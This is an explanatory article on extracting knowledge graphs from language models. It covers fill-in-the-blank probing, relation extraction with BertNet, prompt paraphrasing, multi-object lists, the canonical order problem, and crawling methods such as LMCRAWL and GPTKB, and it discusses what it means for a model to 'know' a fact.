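# Knowledge graphs drawn from language models: extracting relations and connecting concepts by paths

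## What it means to describe a model's knowledge as a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each fact is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (whale, is a, mammal). Subjects and objects are the nodes of the network, and each relation is a labelled arrow, called an edge, from the subject to the object. Traditionally people fill these graphs by hand or write software that extracts facts from documents. Since about 2019 researchers have also built them from language models, which are programs that learn to predict words from very large amounts of text. They ask the model for facts and connect the answers into a graph.

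Training adjusts a language model's weights, which number in the billions in modern models, until the model predicts text well. This process does not produce a list of facts. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can output about a subject, such as whales or Munich, from its weights alone, without a search engine or a supplied document. Turning some of that knowledge into a graph lets people browse it, count it and compare it with other sources. It is much less clear whether the graph represents the model's knowledge or only records what the model wrote.

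### A graph of six facts

Here is a graph small enough to write out by hand:

- (whale, is a, mammal)
- (mammal, has, lungs)
- (lungs, serve for, breathing air)
- (whale, lives in, ocean)
- (shark, lives in, ocean)
- (shark, is a, fish)

"Where does a whale live?" needs one edge. "Does a whale have lungs?" needs two. No triple in the list connects whale to lungs, so an answer has to go from whale to mammal and then from mammal to lungs. A chain like this is a path. In general a path of length *k* is a sequence of triples

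(x₀, r₁, x₁), (x₁, r₂, x₂), …, (xₖ₋₁, rₖ, xₖ)

in which the object of each triple is the subject of the next. The length is the number of edges, or hops. The question about lungs never mentions mammals, and researchers call an unnamed middle node of this kind a bridge entity.

A path can only follow arrows in the direction they point. Whale and shark both point to ocean, but no arrow leaves ocean, so the graph has no path from whale to shark. A path is also not necessarily an argument. The path from whale to mammal to lungs supports the conclusion that whales have lungs, because whales have whatever mammals have in general. Adding (ocean, covers, most of the Earth) also creates a path from whale to most of the Earth, but nothing about the size of whales follows from it.

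The nodes in this example are concepts, which are general kinds, properties or ideas. An entity is a particular named thing, such as Munich or Hammurabi. The difference matters because most of the large graphs that researchers have drawn from models are about entities. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which built the first of these graphs, used software that asked the model further questions only about named entities. Early attempts without a good filter had produced translations and facts about words. In a graph built this way, "whale" can appear as the object of a triple, but the software never asks the model about whales.

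### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues began the practice of testing language models against triples in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They wrote each known triple as a sentence with the object missing ("Dante was born in ___") and measured how highly the model ranked the right word among about 21,000 candidates. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it can fill the blank. Their test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), had about 50,000 facts, most of them from Wikidata and ConceptNet, two existing graphs that later work often uses. Wikidata is a general-purpose graph, mainly of entities, that volunteers write and maintain. ConceptNet grew out of a collection of common-sense sentences and holds everyday relations between words and phrases, such as what birds have or what a pond is for.

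BERT-large, a 2018 Google model with 340 million weights, small by present standards, performed best. On average it ranked the right word first for 32% of the Wikidata facts and 19% of the ConceptNet ones. It did far better on relations with a single answer in each direction, such as "capital of" (74.5%), than on relations where many subjects go with many objects (24%). Some answers marked wrong were arguably correct. For "Birds have ___", BERT ranked "wings" first, but the expected word was "feathers".

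For comparison, Petroni and colleagues also built a graph the older way, by running a relation extractor, a program that finds triples in text, over Wikipedia sentences that expressed the same facts. Even with generous help in matching names, it scored 33.8% on the Wikidata facts, hardly better than BERT, which had no documents to consult. Despite the similar scores, an extracted graph is evidence about the documents, while an elicited graph is evidence about the model. A reader who doubts an extracted triple can check the sentence it came from, but an elicited triple has no such sentence. Its distant origin is still text, and Hu and colleagues describe language models as distillations of large text corpora, but a model can also produce a triple that no document ever contained.

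### The questions nobody thought to ask

LAMA used triples as a source of questions but did not join the answers into a graph. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021) had several BERT-like models fill in blanks from LAMA, extracted triples from the completed sentences, and built one graph per model to measure how much two models differed. But each graph still covered only what LAMA's designers had included.

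Hu and colleagues call this limit availability bias, after the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Any fixed set of questions reveals only knowledge that its designers thought to ask about, so a model might hold many facts that no test score reflects. Hu and colleagues found, for instance, that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini could state a good deal about art periods and hobbies, which existing knowledge graphs do not cover.

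Asking the model directly for an overview does not work either. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, "How many individual persons do you know?" It answered that it does not "know" any individual persons, then offered a figure of millions to billions. For comparison, they counted 1,200,692 persons in GPTKB v1.5, a graph of 100 million triples elicited from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

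The count is less exact than it looks. It adds 1,061,852 entities that the graph classes as "person" to 138,840 that it classes as "human", though the two classes are plainly the same. Ghosh and colleagues treat the total as a lower bound because the extraction surely missed people, but they also estimate that at least 2% of the graph's entities are duplicates under other names, which could inflate the count. A second comparison is less reliable. ChatGPT said that it would know of more men than women, and Ghosh and colleagues mark the answer false because the graph has 1.16 women for every man, but the graph gives a gender for only about 22% of its people. Still, an approximate count that anyone can inspect and correct is more useful than an answer that ranges over three orders of magnitude.

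A crawl makes the count possible. The entities in each answer become the subjects of the next questions, so the model's answers determine what it is asked about.

### What "the model knows this" can mean

Under LAMA's definition, a model knows a triple if it states it when prompted, so a model that completes "A whale is a ___" with "mammal" knows that a whale is a mammal. Elicited graphs rely on this definition. It is easy to apply, but it can miss facts a model knows and credit it with facts it doesn't. A model may fail to give a fact when the prompt is awkwardly worded but give it under another wording. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged this and called their scores a lower bound. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) recounts that Jiang and colleagues then raised BERT's scores significantly by asking for each fact in several ways.

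BERT may also answer correctly only because it has learned which words tend to occur together, as Petroni and colleagues warned. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by inserting a negation into LAMA's sentences or putting a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". According to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy dropped steeply under such changes, though further training made models much more robust. If a model answers "fly" both for what birds can do and for what they cannot, it has linked two words, and it is a stretch to say that it knows a fact about birds.

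One can therefore also require that the model state the triple consistently and use it in inference. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and works out what each would require of a language model. It distinguishes believing something in isolation from holding it within a set of beliefs that is consistent and closed, meaning that the believer also accepts whatever follows from those beliefs. A model that holds that whales are mammals and that mammals have lungs should then also hold that whales have lungs, and it should not agree in the next conversation that a whale is a fish. Taken strictly, this standard is too high for people as well, since nobody accepts everything that follows from what they believe. There is also no agreed definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers and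 computer scientists about which definition they prefer and whether models can be said to know anything.

On the remaining reading, a model knows a triple if the triple is encoded in its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues for looking there. An economist can learn what a person believes by offering a bet and seeing which side the person takes. A model can't collect its winnings and probably wouldn't care about them, but researchers can see every number inside it.

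Herrmann and Levinstein set four further requirements for treating a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones as something like a belief. The pattern should be accurate where the model ought to be right. It should also be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence doesn't change the verdict and negating it reverses the verdict. It should work across subjects, such as cities and numbers, and the model has to use it in working out what to write. Each requirement is a matter of degree, so on this view a model can have something more or less like a belief.

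Some critics reject the whole discussion because they think a system that basically predicts the next word does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favours reproduction, yet it produced animals that get a fair number of things right about the world. Likewise, tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. The reply seems sound, but it shows only that models could have beliefs. Whether a given model has a particular belief still has to be tested.

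One reading can easily be true of a model when another is not. A model's activations may encode that whales have lungs even though the model answers incorrectly when the question is phrased a certain way. Another model may state the fact when asked but never otherwise use it. A crawl records a model's answers to questions, so it gives direct evidence of what the model states. Any claim beyond that needs a separate experiment.

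This is partly why many authors hedge the word "knowledge". In ordinary speech, and in most of philosophy, nobody can know something false, and elicited graphs contain plenty of falsehoods. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) mentions one from OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which placed two wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the base, when they are near the top. A graph meant to describe San Francisco should drop this triple, but one meant to describe the model has to keep it, because the error is as much a part of the model as the right answers are. Hu and colleagues therefore write "knowledge (or beliefs)", adding that the terminology is contentious, and Ghosh and colleagues write "facts (or beliefs)". A belief need not be true, but by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards the model must use it internally, which no list of answers can establish. The word "statement" is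 duller but safer, because it carries neither requirement.

### Epistemic twins

Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), who built the largest of these graphs, propose in *Epistemic Twins* to build a large symbolic approximation of a given model, one that people can read because it consists of explicit statements instead of numerical weights. They contrast this "epistemic twin" with the two usual ways of studying a model. Benchmarks score the model on tasks fixed in advance, without looking inside it. Mechanistic interpretability traces an output back to the weights responsible for it. Both, they argue, confine investigators to their own hypotheses, because investigators must know what to look for in order to find it. To build an epistemic twin, investigators would first write down as much as possible of what the model states and only then examine it.

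In their audit, Ghosh and colleagues plotted the dates in the GPT-4.1 graph and found two sharp spikes in the eighteenth century, at 1753 (2,934 occurrences) and 1758 (4,233 occurrences). Most of the triples gave the year in which somebody first described a plant or an animal. Carl Linnaeus published the works that began modern botanical and zoological naming in 1753 and 1758, respectively. A benchmark designer would probably not have written a question to find this pattern. The method also works on a commercial model whose weights are secret, where tracing weights is not an option, because it needs only the model's answers.

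Giordano and colleagues report a proposal that such twins eventually accompany models as a standard auditing tool, like model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model. That is still some way off. Three large graphs cost about $3,500, more than $14,000 and $7,000, and their makers built each one once, from one model, one starting entity and one language. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) listed as open questions whether such an extraction ever ends, whether a second run gives the same result, and how much the result depends on the settings.

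The claim to do without hypotheses is also somewhat overstated. Somebody still chooses the prompt, the language and the rule for which nodes to follow, and the triple format leaves out whatever does not fit a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Giordano and colleagues ran the same model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, on the same topic, San Francisco, and got 63,900 facts in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Perhaps the model holds more about the city in Spanish, but it may equally just generate more text in Spanish, and we can't tell which from the totals. Although the result of such an extraction is called a twin, they describe it as a lower bound on what the model holds.

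### Same nodes, missing edges, unused connections

A model produces names, and the same name can refer to different things. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of Munich, which is both a city and a 2005 film. If software treats the two as one node, the graph gains a path from the actor Mathieu Amalric, who appears in the film, through Munich to Bavaria, even though both triples on the path are true. The opposite error is to treat "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region" as separate nodes, which can break paths that should exist.

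Some edges are also missing. Marriage is symmetric, so every spouse triple should have a matching triple with subject and object exchanged. Ghosh and colleagues found the matching triple for only 16% of the spouse triples in the GPT-4.1 graph. A missing triple may mean that the model lacks the fact or that it left the fact out of one particular answer, and the graph doesn't show which.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the model uses the connections shown in the graph. A reader can infer from (whale, is a, mammal) and (mammal, has, lungs) that whales have lungs, but the model that produced both triples may fail to. It may also give the right answer without using the link through mammals, because it was trained on many sentences about whales coming up for air.

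## Extracting triples for a chosen relation

To extract a triple such as (whale, is a, mammal) from a language model, a researcher must first decide which part to fix. In one family of methods, researchers fix a relation, such as "is a", "borders" or "is a place for", and look for the subjects and objects that go with it.

### From a filled blank to a triple

Swamy and colleagues used the simplest version for their graphs of BERT-like models. A model first completed a sentence such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" with its most probable word. A parser, which is a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, then picked out a subject, a relation and an object. If the model fills in "Einstein", the parser should return something like (theory of relativity, developed by, Einstein).

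Parsing a sentence often fails to produce the right triple. Swamy and colleagues tried two standard parsing libraries, spaCy and Textacy, and then added their own rules to spaCy. One sentence described an ad that Sony paid for and that ran during the Super Bowl. spaCy extracted nothing from it, and Textacy extracted (ad, was paid, Sony), which omits the word "by". The custom rules recovered (ad, paid by, Sony) but also produced (ad, shown by, The Super Bowl), which wrongly makes the Super Bowl the broadcaster. In another sentence, a court accepted that Dublin colleges could require Gaelic of their teachers. The custom rules reduced this to (Dublin colleges, teach, Gaelic), a claim that isn't in the sentence.

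A more basic problem is that the model supplied only the word "Sony", so the triple about the Super Bowl contains nothing that came from the model. Its content comes from a sentence somebody else wrote, and its error comes from the parser. Swamy and colleagues wanted the method for comparing models, and it is safer for that purpose because every model gets the same sentences and parser. For example, they could see RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT, improve during training. After one pass through the training text it yielded (teachers, follow, as curricula), and after three passes it yielded (teachers, follow, curricula).

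### BertNet: searching for pairs

*BertNet* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) extracts triples without ready-made sentences or a parser. The user defines a relation with a short prompt, such as "The potential risk of A is B", and as few as two example pairs, such as (eating candy, tooth decay). The software then searches for other pairs that the language model rates as likely in place of A and B.

The method first generates more prompts from the original one. It inserts an example pair into the prompt, has OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrase the resulting sentence, and then removes the pair. It repeats this with the new prompts until it has at least ten that differ clearly in wording. GPT-3 only helps to word the prompts, and all the answers come from the model under study.

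Some paraphrases stray from the intended meaning, so the software gives each one a weight. To do this it needs a score for how well a pair fits a prompt. For a subject *h*, an object *t* and a prompt *p*, the score is

f(h, t, p) = α · log P(h, t | p) + (1 − α) · min{log P(h | p), log P(t | p, h)}

Here P(h | p) is the probability that the model assigns to the subject in its position, P(t | p, h) is the probability of the object once the subject is in place, and P(h, t | p) is the product of the two. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a score closer to zero is better. Hao and colleagues set α to 2/3, which gives full weight to the lower of the two log-probabilities and two-thirds weight to the other. This makes it harder for a very common word to make up for an unsuitable word paired with it.

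A prompt gets a large weight if the example pairs score well under it on average and a small weight if they score badly. The weights, wₚ, add up to 1. The consistency of a new pair is its weighted average score over all the prompts:

consistency(h, t) = Σₚ wₚ · f(h, t, p)

Computing this for every possible pair would take far too long. RoBERTa has a vocabulary of 50,265 words and word pieces, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs even if every subject and object is a single piece. The software therefore starts with only the "min" part of the score, averaged over the prompts. If it is searching for 100 pairs, it keeps the best 100 found so far. When a subject's own score is below the lowest of these, the software skips every pair with that subject, because adding an object can't raise the minimum. Once it has a large pool of candidates, it ranks them again by their full consistency and keeps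 the top ones. One relation took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card.

Hao and colleagues also allowed each entity to appear at most ten times, so that a few common words would not fill the results. This makes the results more varied but also affects the shape of the graph, since no more than ten animals could point to "mammal", even if the model could produce more.

The table gives results for RoBERTa, which is now an old and very small model. Three human annotators judged each triple, and it counted as accepted if at least two called it true.

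| Relations | Triples kept | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 from ConceptNet | 6,700 | 88.0% |
| 20 from ConceptNet | 24,300 | 81.6% |
| 20 from ConceptNet | 230,000 | 55.0% |
| 12 written by hand | 2,200 | 81.8% |
| 12 written by hand | 7,300 | 68.6% |
| 12 written by hand | 23,600 | 58.6% |
| 487 taken from analogy questions | 122,200 | 65.3% |

The graph's accuracy therefore depends heavily on where one stops extracting triples. The largest ConceptNet graph has roughly 126,000 acceptable triples, about twenty times as many as the smallest, but also about 104,000 that the annotators would not accept.

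"Accepted" is also a generous standard. Annotators had to mark a general statement true as long as it made sense, so a phone can be in a bag but not in a fridge. Even so, they often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement this low, I would not read much into small differences, such as 67% for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, against 63% for the BERT model it came from.

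### What averaging over wordings can repair

Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly affect accuracy. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, wrote fifty prompts for asking BERT-large which countries share a border. With the prompt "[country] borders ___.", BERT's top prediction was a real neighbour 80% of the time. Removing the full stop lowered this to 13%. Adding ", which is a country" after the blank raised it to 82%, with or without a full stop. BERT probably tends to predict punctuation at the end of a sentence, so the 13% reflects that tendency much more than its knowledge of geography.

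An invented example, using the relation "is capable of" and three equally weighted wordings, shows how averaging helps. English has the idiom "pigs might fly", so under "A might B" a model could give "pig" a probability of 1 in 100 and then "fly" 1 in 10. In base-10 logarithms these are −2 and −1, so BertNet's score is −2 + ⅔ × (−1), or about −2.7. The other scores in the table come from made-up probabilities in the same way.

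| Wording | (pig, fly) | (pig, dig) |
|---|---|---|
| A might B | −2.7 | −4.3 |
| A can B | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| A is able to B | −6.0 | −4.3 |
| Average | −4.6 | −4.1 |

Under the first wording alone, the false pair scores much higher than digging. Digging has the higher average across the three wordings because the idiom raises the score for flying pigs in only one of them.

Averaging over wordings cannot remove an error that all of them share. For example, many people wrongly believe that ostriches bury their heads in the sand. A model that learned this from its training text may rate the pair highly under "can", "is able to" and any other phrasing. The pair's consistently high scores are then good evidence that the model learned the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

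Averaging can also hurt the results if the paraphrases change the meaning. Across the hand-written relations, Hao and colleagues found that annotators accepted 60% of RoBERTa's triples with the original prompt, 69% with the best single paraphrase and 73% with all the prompts together. But using all the prompts instead of the best paraphrase helped only nine of the fourteen relations they list. For "place for", acceptance rose from 63% to 89%, while for "prevent" it fell from 60% to 40%. Perhaps some paraphrases of "prevent" meant something closer to "reduce" or "protect", which apply to different pairs.

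### Relations with several objects

A person has one place of birth, but a country can have many neighbours and a musician can play many instruments. Extracting a relation that can have many answers requires deciding where to end the list, as well as getting a correct first answer from the model.

Singhania and colleagues had BERT-large rank up to 500 candidate objects for each subject and compared five rules for choosing among them. They measured precision, the share of chosen objects that are correct, and recall, the share of correct objects that the rule chose. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. The best rule kept a fixed number of top candidates for each relation and reached an F1 of only 49.5%.

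Part of the difficulty is that correct answers have to share the same total probability. For Singapore's neighbours, BERT gave Malaysia 0.7 and Thailand, which is wrong, 0.1. India has many more neighbours, and Bhutan, which is correct, got only 0.02. Any cut-off low enough to keep Bhutan would also accept Thailand as a neighbour of Singapore.

Using BERT itself to decide which candidates to keep did not work either. When Singhania and colleagues prompted it for the number of objects to expect, it nearly always gave a number above ten. When they prompted it to judge whether each candidate was correct, it predicted "yes" so often that F1 dropped to 8%. Even the best cut-off for each subject would have given an F1 of only 61.3%, partly because about 28% of the correct objects never appeared among the candidates.

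Newer models write out the whole list, so nobody has to choose a cut-off, but the model must avoid repeating items and stop at the right point. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B produce each item without repeating earlier ones when naming three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. Before each item, the models raised the scores of all three answers, and later layers then lowered the scores of those already written.

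Both models named three correct cities for about 70% of countries, but three correct songs or films for only 10 to 15% of artists and actors. Some of these failures come from outdated reference lists and strict matching, which rejected "Mission: Impossible" where the list had the full title of a sequel. Others probably occur because the artist or actor is obscure.

### The canonical order problem

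People usually write lists in a familiar order, such as the planets outwards from the Sun or the German states alphabetically. Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Order Problem*, tested whether language models depend on this order. They chose 37 sets whose members rarely change, from the six Nobel Prize categories to 267 popes, and asked models to list every member of each set.

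In some runs the model wrote its whole answer itself. In others the researchers began the answer with the first item in the usual order, one random item, or several items in shuffled order. They averaged the scores for the shuffled condition over 25 runs. The table shows F1 scores for sets of more than 50 items, using four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights.

| Start of the list | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
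|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3 | 50.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| First item in the usual order | 36.4 | 66.2 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| One random item | 24.6 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Several shuffled items | 13.0 | 34.6 | 48.2 | 57.5 |

Shuffling hurts every model badly, including the largest. The damage is much smaller on sets of fewer than 15 items, where the 27B model loses only 2.5 points compared with starting from nothing. The benefit of supplying the correct first item is less certain. Schrader and colleagues describe it as the best condition throughout. It is the best when they combine all set sizes, but the 27B model did slightly better on large sets with no help.

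The shuffled condition is also closest to ordinary practice, because someone extending a graph usually has a few of the facts already and asks for the rest. When Schrader and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B nine random German states and asked it to complete the list, it tended to leave out Bremen, although it would most likely list all sixteen if it started from the beginning.

To find out why, Schrader and colleagues converted the activations of successive layers into rankings of possible next words. In the middle layers, the members of the set rose together towards the top of the rankings. In later layers, they began to line up in the usual order when the list had started with the first item. When it had started with the last item, the remaining items showed hardly any order. Schrader and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the members, sorts them and then selects the next one. They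 suspect that it learned the order from lists in its training text, but did not test this by changing the training.

In their Formula 1 example, several world champions missing from the final list had ranked high among the candidates, especially early on, but never came first when the model chose a name.

One remedy is to ask for a long list in parts. AKBC (2026), a workshop on automated knowledge base construction, ran a competition in which systems had to fill in six fixed relations without consulting outside sources. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes an entry built on Mistral-Small-24B. To list an award's winners, the system makes one general request, four requests for successive periods and a last one for less prominent or non-Western winners. Replacing these six requests with a single one lowered F1 for award winners from 0.25 to zero on the validation data, though the exact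 size of the drop is uncertain because the data included only ten awards. In the final test, the full system reached an F1 of 0.37 on award winners, compared with 0.95 on countries that share a land border.

Some questions have no answer, such as which countries share a land border with New Zealand or in which city a living person died. A model asked for an object will often invent one, so REAP first checks whether one should exist. Without this check, F1 for city of death fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Bui and colleagues decided against asking each question repeatedly and taking a vote, because of the cost and because confident wrong answers can win, as in the ostrich problem.

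### Starting from a schema

A graph of a whole subject needs several relations that fit together. In *Generating Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs from Large Language Models*, Parović, Li and Du (2025) had a model choose these relations before generating any facts. Given the word "books" and one human-made example from another graph, the model produced a schema, a list of the types of thing the graph may contain and the relations allowed between them. In this schema, a book can have an author, a publisher, a genre, an award, a character and a series.

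For each relation, the model first names 20 pairs, such as a book and its author. It then fills in the other information the schema requires about each pair, and names up to ten more books with the same author, publisher or other related entity. Parović and colleagues alternated these last two steps until they had filled in the schema four times. With Llama 3.1 70B, the number of books grew from 71 to 996, then to 4,451 and 16,373.

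Errors increased as the graph grew. After the first round, more than 80% of the items of most types matched an entry in Wikidata, but these were a few hundred famous items. To slow the decline, Parović and colleagues had the model check each list of new books. The model wrote questions about its own answers, answered each question separately so that a mistake in one would not affect the others, and then revised the list. Checking a list took about 40 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds to produce it.

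| Llama's graph of books | With checking | Without checking |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 26,466 | 53,049 |
| Entities that match Wikidata | 52.4% | 42.5% |
| Relation triples | 58,796 | 126,224 |
| Tested triples that match Wikidata | 59.2% | 52.2% |

Checking made the graph cleaner but much smaller. By these figures, about 14,000 entities in the checked graph match Wikidata, compared with about 22,500 in the unchecked one. The checks may have rejected some real books, and removing any book also removed a starting point for finding others.

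The match rates understate how good the triples are. Parović and colleagues examined 180 triples from the last round that did not match and found that only 77 were wrong. In 65 cases the two graphs used different words, such as "Pulitzer Prize" and "Pulitzer Prize for Fiction", and in 38 cases Wikidata lacked the fact. For example, it listed several characters for *Frankenstein* but not Victor Frankenstein.

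### Fixed and open vocabularies

A fixed set of relations makes gaps easier to interpret. If the schema includes "has publisher" and a book has no publisher in the graph, the model either gave no answer or gave one that the software discarded. A fixed set also makes it easy to compare two models, or a model and Wikidata, relation by relation. The drawback is the availability bias that Hu and colleagues describe. A model may contain a lot of information about how books were banned or translated, but this schema has no relations for recording it.

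The alternative is to let the model generate the relations. According to *Beyond Questions* (2026), the prompt for the GPTKB graphs gives a subject and tells the model to "return all facts that you know". It requires only one relation, "instanceOf", which states what kind of thing the subject is. The model supplies the rest, so the graph can contain relations that were not specified in advance.

A graph drawn from a language model can also contain the same relation under many names. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports 936,000 distinct relation names in its graph from GPT-4.1, and 381,000 after software merged those it classed as equivalent. A search for publishers under one relation name may miss those listed under another. If a book has no publisher under any name, the model may just have generated other triples about the book instead.

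## Growing a graph from one starting entity

Researchers can also fix the subject and let the model supply the relations and objects. Each answer contains names that can become new subjects, so a graph can grow from a single starting entity, called the seed.

### A crawl by hand

The software needs a queue, which is a waiting list of subjects, and a record of every name that has ever been in it. At the start both contain only the seed. The crawl then repeats four steps:

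1. Take the subject at the front of the queue and ask the model for triples about it.
2. Add those triples to the graph.
3. Pick out the objects that are named entities, leaving aside dates, measurements and general terms.
4. Put each entity that isn't on record yet at the back of the queue.

It ends when the queue is empty or when it reaches a limit that somebody has set.

Singapore's Merlion, a statue with a lion's head and a fish's body, makes a convenient seed. These are some of GPT-4.1's triples about it from *GPTKB v1.5*, lightly tidied:

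- (Merlion statue, instance of, statue)
- (Merlion statue, current location, Merlion Park)
- (Merlion statue, designer, Lim Nang Seng)
- (Merlion statue, faced, Marina Bay)
- (Merlion statue, has replica, Sentosa Merlion)
- (Merlion statue, height, 8.6 metres)

"Statue" is a general kind and "8.6 metres" is a measurement, so only the other four objects enter the queue. The answers in the later rounds are made up to show the bookkeeping.

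| Round | Subject | Entities in the answer | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merlion statue | Merlion Park, Lim Nang Seng, Marina Bay, Sentosa Merlion | Merlion Park, Lim Nang Seng, Marina Bay, Sentosa Merlion |
| 2 | Merlion Park | Singapore, Marina Bay | Lim Nang Seng, Marina Bay, Sentosa Merlion, Singapore |
| 2 | Lim Nang Seng | Singapore, Merlion statue | Marina Bay, Sentosa Merlion, Singapore |
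| 2 | Marina Bay | Singapore, Marina Bay Sands | Sentosa Merlion, Singapore, Marina Bay Sands |
| 2 | Sentosa Merlion | Sentosa, Merlion statue | Singapore, Marina Bay Sands, Sentosa |
| 3 | Singapore | Malaysia, Lee Kuan Yew, Marina Bay | Marina Bay Sands, Sentosa, Malaysia, Lee Kuan Yew |

The answer about Lim Nang Seng adds nothing to the queue because both names in it are already recorded, but it adds two edges to the graph. Edges like these create loops and alternative routes. Without them, the crawl would produce only a branching tree. By the third round, the crawl has moved from the statue to the neighbouring country and a prime minister.

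New names go to the back of the queue, so the software processes every entity one hop from the seed before any entity two hops away. This is breadth-first search, and it means that the round in which an entity first appears equals the length of the shortest path to it from the seed. The GPT-4.1 graph stores this length, called the depth, for each entity, along with the subject whose answer first mentioned it, so a reader can trace any entity back to the seed. Finding a short path between two entities other than the seed takes a separate search.

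### LMCRAWL: many small requests

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, were, as far as they knew, the first to build a graph from a model with only a seed entity to start from. They wanted very few false triples, so their program, LMCRAWL, replaces the single request in step 1 with a series of smaller ones. The model was a version of GPT-3. For Barack Obama, the series goes like this:

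1. **Other names.** The model completes "Barack Obama is also known as" three times.
2. **Relations.** The model sees seven entities with their relations from Wikidata and then lists relations for Obama, such as "spouse" and "child".
3. **Other wordings.** The model describes each relation in three other ways.
4. **Objects.** The model gives the objects for each name and each wording, such as Sasha Obama and Malia Obama for "child". LMCRAWL keeps an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it.

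Because the model proposes the relations, the graph can contain some that nobody planned for. For sports teams, GPT-3 repeatedly suggested the mascot and the largest win, two relations that Wikidata did not record.

In the last step the model may also answer "Don't know". To show it when to do so, Cohen and colleagues asked it about facts in Wikidata and collected questions it got wrong. The prompt contains ten worked examples, five with correct answers and five that pair a question the model got wrong with the answer "Don't know". One of these asks for the birthplace of the footballer Ferydoon Zandi, which GPT-3 had answered incorrectly. The option also limits errors from bad paraphrases. The model sometimes produced a nonsensical name or wording, but it then usually answered "Don't know" when asked for the object.

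Cohen and colleagues tested LMCRAWL on 100 seeds from 25 categories, half chosen at random and half from entities with many facts in Wikidata. They also tested it on 20 very famous seeds, such as Aristotle, Canada and *Hamlet*. They compared it with a basic version without paraphrases or "Don't know". The table gives averages per seed.

| Seeds | Hops | Basic version: precision | Correct triples | LMCRAWL: precision | Correct triples |
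|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mixed | 1 | 54.6% | 6.2 | 83.3% | 5.4 |
| 100 mixed | 2 | 43.4% | 26.1 | 82.0% | 21.4 |
| 20 famous | 1 | 80.3% | 14.4 | 91.5% | 11.0 |
| 20 famous | 2 | 62.1% | 82.3 | 90.9% | 61.2 |

In the basic version, precision drops sharply at the second hop because a wrong object becomes a subject, and the model must then describe something that may not exist or may be unrelated to the seed. LMCRAWL nearly avoids this drop. Its errors include a triple stating that computer science is named after Alan Turing.

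On a separate set of 20 seeds, Cohen and colleagues added the parts one at a time. At two hops, "Don't know" raised precision from 56% to 72% but cut the number of correct triples from 88 to 46. Adding paraphrasing raised the number to 70 and precision to 86%. The extra precision probably comes from the rule that two wordings must agree.

The two-hop precision for the mixed seeds is approximate because people checked only a fifth of those triples. A program checked the rest by searching Google for the subject and relation and looking for the object in the first 40 words of the results. Cohen and colleagues examined 500 triples that the program had rejected and 500 that it had accepted. They found that 22% of the rejected triples were true and only 4.1% of the accepted ones were false, so the real precision may be somewhat higher.

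The more serious drawback is the number of requests. If an entity has four names and ten relations, each worded in four ways, the last step alone takes 160 requests. A typical mixed seed yielded about five correct triples. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two hops because of the cost and because they expected errors to multiply with more hops.

### GPTKB: one request for everything

Hu and colleagues dropped the separate requests because they would not scale. Their system, GPTKB, requests all the triples about an entity in a single prompt. They sent these prompts to GPT-4o-mini in batches of 10,000 entities, running up to 100 batches in parallel.

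GPT-4o-mini also identified which objects were named entities, processing many names per request. Existing software did this poorly because it was trained mostly on full sentences, whereas a crawl produces names without surrounding text.

Hu and colleagues started the crawl from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a system of linked documents. It reached the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in one hop, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. They stopped it at depth 10, after 27 hours. By then they had queried the model on 5.8 million entities and received triples for 2.9 million of them. The crawl produced 101 million triples and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

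Only 37 million of these triples have an entity as their object. The other 64 million end in a date, a number or a phrase, so no path can continue through them.

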